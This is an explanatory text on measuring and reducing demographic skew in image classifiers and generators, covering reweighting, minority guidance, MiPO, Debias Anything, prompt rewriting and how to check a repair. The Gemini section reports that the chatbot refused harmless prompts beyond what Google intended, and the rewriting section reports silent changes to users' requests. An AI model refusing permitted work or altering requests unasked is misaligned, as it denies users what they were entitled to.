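If photographs of a group are scarce, a developer can generate some. In *D3G*, Hickmon (2025) used generated pictures to help CLIP recognise ten professions without retraining it. Stable Diffusion XL generated pictures of people of different races, genders and ages in each profession. The program averaged the embeddings of these pictures and mixed the result with the embedding of the profession's name. CLIP then compared each test photograph with this mixture instead of the name alone.

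With five pictures per prompt, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on which attributes the prompts mentioned. But pictures from prompts that mentioned no race, gender or age raised accuracy by 0.7 points, so the variety of people may not explain the gain. Hickmon also searched for the best mixture of text and pictures. If this search used the test photographs, it could not have lowered the score, because text alone was one of the options. In the test set, 91% of the people are White and 81% are men, so overall accuracy depends little on results for anyone else.

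Training a new model on generated pictures is riskier, because the new model learns the old one's defaults. In the lawyer example, guidance with a weight of 1 reduced women's share from 20% to about 6%. If a second model learns from those pictures and uses the same guidance, their share falls to 0.4%, provided women are still half the people in its training set.

Researchers call this kind of loss over successive rounds model collapse. It can happen by chance even without guidance. A group that makes up 0.1% of a model's output has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 generated pictures. If it is absent, a model trained only on those pictures has no examples of the group to learn from.

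Keeping real photographs in the training set limits how far a minority's share can shrink when models train on generated pictures. If women make up 20% of the original photographs of lawyers, and those photographs are half the lawyer pictures in every round of training, women can't fall below 10% of the total. A developer can also name the missing group in the prompt, but has to check the results because generators sometimes draw the majority group anyway. If a model trained on the added pictures becomes more accurate on generated pictures but not on real photographs, the added pictures haven't solved the problem.

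### Reweighting the training set

Instead of changing the dataset, a developer can make each rare picture count for more during training. To give every group the same total weight, each picture gets:

weight = 1 / (number of groups × the group's share)

For a 95 to 5 split, the weight is 1 / (2 × 0.95), or 0.53, for the large group and 1 / (2 × 0.05), or 10, for the small one. The earlier classifier, which mislabels 2% of the large group and 40% of the small one, has an ordinary error rate of 3.9% but a weighted error rate of 21%. Halving the small group's errors would lower the ordinary rate by one percentage point and the weighted rate by ten.

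Giving the rare and common groups equal total weight makes training depend heavily on a few pictures. In a set of 1,000, the 50 rare pictures then have half the total weight. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², gives 190, so in this respect the weighted set is equivalent to only 190 equally weighted pictures. A mislabelled picture in the small group also does 19 times as much damage as one in the large group.

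A large network may memorise the 50 rare pictures. Once it labels every training picture correctly and confidently, the penalties are close to zero, and multiplying them by ten changes little. If the network still fails on new members of the group, increasing the weight further is unlikely to help. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that weights can matter more for models like CLIP, which see billions of examples only a few times each and don't fit them all.

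They nevertheless chose to discard common pictures instead of reweighting, because earlier research had found that discarding tends to work better. Waterbirds illustrates a possible reason. If 95% of the birds have the matching background, a network trained with weights can still use the background to classify most pictures and memorise the exceptions. If the developer discards matching pictures until they are half the set, the background no longer predicts the type of bird, so the network has to learn the bird itself. However, with a 95 to 5 split, discarding leaves only 100 of every 1,000 pictures.

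If the only problem is that a category is rarer in training than in use, the developer can correct the classifier's answers without retraining it. For example, if two categories are split 95 to 5 in training but are equally common in use, the developer can correct for the difference by multiplying the odds for the rare one by 19. Odds of 0.53 to 1 then become about 10 to 1, and the classifier picks the rare category. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

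### Worst-group training

The smallest group isn't always the one with the most errors, so worst-group training adjusts the weights as it goes to reduce the average penalty of whichever group is doing worst. In a common version, the program multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × its average penalty) after every step, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. η controls how fast the weights change. If η is 1 and two equally weighted groups have average penalties of 0.1 and 0.9, their new weights are about 0.31 and 0.69.

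The method requires a group label for every training picture, and it can't protect a group that nobody listed. It can also put too much weight on a group whose pictures have many wrong category labels, because the penalty for that group stays high until the network memorises the mistakes.

Like fixed weights, worst-group training loses much of its effect once a network fits every training picture. Developers can stop training earlier or use stronger weight decay, then choose the version that is most accurate for the worst group on new pictures. But strong weight decay can make a network merge rare categories. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary reweighting is competitive for classifiers, so it is a sensible first choice when the groups are known.

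### Minority guidance and MiPO

For a generator, the repair that takes the least compute may be to change the guidance weight or other sampling settings. Roos and colleagues found that this can reduce the skew without retraining. Minority guidance goes further by steering each picture towards rare kinds of image.

This requires a rarity score. One common method adds heavy noise to a picture, has the network estimate the clean original, and measures how far the estimate is from that original. In the example where 20% of faces have glasses, with glasses coded as 1 and no glasses as 0, the estimate under heavy noise is about 0.2. That is 0.2 away from a face without glasses and 0.8 away from a face with them, so the rarer face gets the higher score.

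Steering by such a score can be slow and make pictures worse. Kim and colleagues tested MinorityPrompt, which adjusts the text separately for each prompt. It took 63 seconds per picture instead of one. The average score on ImageReward, an automatic estimate of how much people would like a picture, fell from 0.184 to −0.026.

Their own method, Minority Preference Optimization (MiPO), does the extra work once, during fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion generates several pictures for each caption, and a program scores their rarity. Fine-tuning then makes the rarer pictures in each set more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The process uses over 100,000 captions but no photographs. The fine-tuned model again takes one second per picture. Its average ImageReward score was 0.228, slightly above the original model's. On two other automatic measures, its pictures scored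 somewhat worse than the original model's but better than MinorityPrompt's.

Kim and colleagues then used the models as classifiers to test whether generating rarer pictures also improves recognition. The table shows accuracy before and after MiPO.

| Test set | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% → 87.9% | 88.6% → 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with distorted pictures | 57.7% → 59.8% | 64.6% → 65.3% |
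| Tiny ImageNet | 46.5% → 47.3% | 51.5% → 55.3% |
| Caltech | 97.8% → 99.5% | 99.7% → 99.9% |
| SUN09 | 64.7% → 68.3% | 64.7% → 69.3% |
| VOC2007 | 81.8% → 76.8% | 82.4% → 80.8% |

Recognition improved in most of these tests, although the gain of less than one point on Tiny ImageNet could be chance, because the researchers used only 2,000 of its pictures. On the LabelMe dataset, Stable Diffusion 1.5's accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.3%. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses on LabelMe and VOC2007 to unclear labels and pictures with several objects. Everyday photographs often contain several objects, so those losses matter to developers.

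Fine-tuning helped more when it affected early generation steps than late ones. Accuracy on atypical CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 73.1% to 81.7% when fine-tuning affected only the first 20 of 50 steps, but only to 73.8% when it affected only the last 20. Accuracy on typical pictures also rose by about three points, so part of the benefit may come from fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning the same model with a reward unrelated to rarity would help separate the two effects.

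"Minority" in this research means a statistically rare picture, not a social group. An odd camera angle can score as highly as a rare kind of person, so MiPO won't necessarily produce more women when someone asks for an engineer.

### Debias Anything

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, let the operator choose a group's share directly. The operator describes the groups in words, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". A model that matches pictures with text converts both sentences into embeddings, and the difference between them gives a direction from "man" to "woman". A small additional network estimates where each unfinished picture will end up along that direction.

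The program generates pictures in batches. If the target is 50% women in a batch of 100, at each step it ranks the unfinished pictures by how much they resemble women, then steers the top 50 towards "woman" and the other 50 towards "man". Each picture moves towards the group it already resembles, as far as the target allows.

Steering by group alone made the pictures more alike. In one set of examples, every face was centred and looked straight at the camera. The researchers therefore also steered towards rare pictures, using a method similar to minority guidance, and this restored some of the variety.

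The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts for doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. The table gives the distance from equal shares, where 0 is perfect, and includes published results for two other methods.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | none |
| Fine-tuning for fairness | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | a classifier for each attribute, and retraining |
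| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | labelled examples |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 | a few sentences |

Under the usual definition of this distance, 0.564 corresponds to a 90 to 10 split between two genders and 0.200 to a 64 to 36 split, so Debias Anything removed much but not all of the skew. A developer who has labelled examples and only needs to fix gender or age would do better with DiffLens, but Debias Anything was the only method compared with a distance below 0.21 for all three attributes.

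The method can't produce what the generator has barely learned. Male nurses, for example, remained hard to generate. Changing the share of one attribute can also change the share of another. In tests on celebrity faces, adjusting the share of people with glasses changed the share of women. The target applies to a whole batch, so it doesn't determine what someone who asks for a single picture will get. d'Audiffret and colleagues also warn that an operator could use the method to set a group's share to zero.

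### Hidden prompt rewriting

Some companies add the missing variety to the prompt before it reaches the image model. In early trials of DALL·E 3, the people in the pictures were mostly White, young and female. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT, which rewrites users' prompts for the image model, to describe more varied people.

Tuning raised the system's score on OpenAI's own measure of how well it handled such prompts from 60.8 to 64.0. Having a second language model revise the prompt raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI released the simpler version, partly to avoid delays. The repair missed some prompts entirely, including those for pastors and judges in Ferreira's 2024 audit.

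Rewriting a prompt can also change what the user asked for. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to nonhuman things. In a concert scene, describing the guitarist as Asian also affected the description of the violinist, whose race the prompt had left open.

Anyone who tests a generator needs to know whether prompt rewriting is on. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that it is on by default for Imagen models, but developers can turn it off.

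### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failed attempt to make generated images more diverse came in early 2024, soon after Google's chatbot Gemini began producing pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to show White people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February that Google had paused the feature.

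The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse pictures of any group.

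Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning changed the image model or the prompts. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* discusses the case as an example of chatbots rewriting prompts to make up for a lack of diversity in their training data. Either method could cause this error. The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention ethnicity, so a rule that adds variety whenever a prompt omits ethnicity would apply to it just as it would to "a doctor".

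According to Raghavan, a prompt like "football players" should produce a range of people, while a request for a particular kind of person or a historical setting should produce an accurate picture. Google's later models haven't always produced a range of people for general prompts. In Balestri's February 2026 audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image showed almost only White people for neutral prompts.

### Which shares to aim for

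Smith and colleagues found that most studies of fairness in image generators aim either for equal shares of each group or for real-world shares, such as those in labour statistics, without defending the choice. Many generators meet neither standard. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

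The argument for showing groups at their real shares is that it doesn't mislead people. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that pictures can change beliefs about how common a group is. If women are 10% of a country's firefighters, pictures that show 50% could suggest that the shortage is over. But at 10%, someone who asks for one picture of a firefighter will get a man about nine times out of ten, which may reinforce the idea that the job is for men. People who agree that pictures shape beliefs can still disagree about whether a generator should show the workforce as it is.

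Giving each group an equal share makes every group visible and requires no statistics, but the result depends on which groups are listed. A generator can also reach a 50/50 split while drawing one of the groups badly.

Raghavan's standard puts the user's request first. This is the easiest rule to defend when someone requests "a Black teacher", but it doesn't determine who should appear for "a teacher". OpenAI acknowledges that its default may not match the population of any particular place and plans to let users customise the results.

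When a prompt names a real time and place, each group's real share of the population there is usually the better target, because the user asked for that setting. For a fully open prompt, no statistic can determine the right target. A company can at least publish the target it chose and explain why, so that users know what the default is meant to show.

### When people don't want to be included

Adding people to a dataset doesn't always benefit them. Bergman and colleagues point out that being represented in a dataset typically means being under surveillance, which some communities may not want. Careless efforts at inclusion can also exploit people or turn them into objects of study. Some groups already appear too often. Predictive policing systems in the United States, for example, over-represent African Americans, who have had little power over how the systems work.

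In police face search, training on more Black women's faces might reduce false matches, which would protect innocent women in the database. But it could also help the police find Black women more reliably, which some of them may not want.

Sony got consent from the people photographed for FHIBE, paid them and gave them the right to withdraw, which addresses part of this objection. These measures don't help people who object to the product itself, and Bergman and colleagues warn that debates about representation shouldn't distract from the question of whether to deploy a system at all. Reweighting the data or changing a threshold requires no new training pictures, but testers still need some photographs of each group to check whether the repair worked.

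### Checking a repair

Before making a repair, the developer should write down the target and how far the result may be from it. Smith and colleagues warn that otherwise any reduction in a gap can look like success. The check then has four parts.

1. Repeat the original test. Use the same prompts, settings and number of pictures for a generator, and new photographs of the same kind for a classifier. If a group's share rises from 10% to 20%, with 400 pictures before and 400 after, the margin of error for the change is about five points. The labelling tool should be different from any model that guided the repair, because a generator steered by one model's idea of a woman may satisfy that model without looking right to people.

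2. Look at groups and combinations that the repair didn't target. Shares that are on target for gender and for race separately can still leave out Black women. Age, disability, clothing and background can also change when a developer adjusts only gender or race.

3. Compare each group with its own earlier result. If a classifier's error rates go from 2% and 40% to 40% and 40%, the gap has closed only because the first group is worse off. Picture quality, how well pictures fit their prompts, and performance on unrelated tasks also need a comparison with the original model.

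4. Test specific prompts as well as open ones. These should include requests for a named group, for the opposite of a stereotype, for a historical scene and for a place with no people in it. "A doctor" might now produce a range of people, but "a male nurse" should still produce a man, "a Viking longship crew in the year 900" should fit the period, and "an empty beach" should stay empty.
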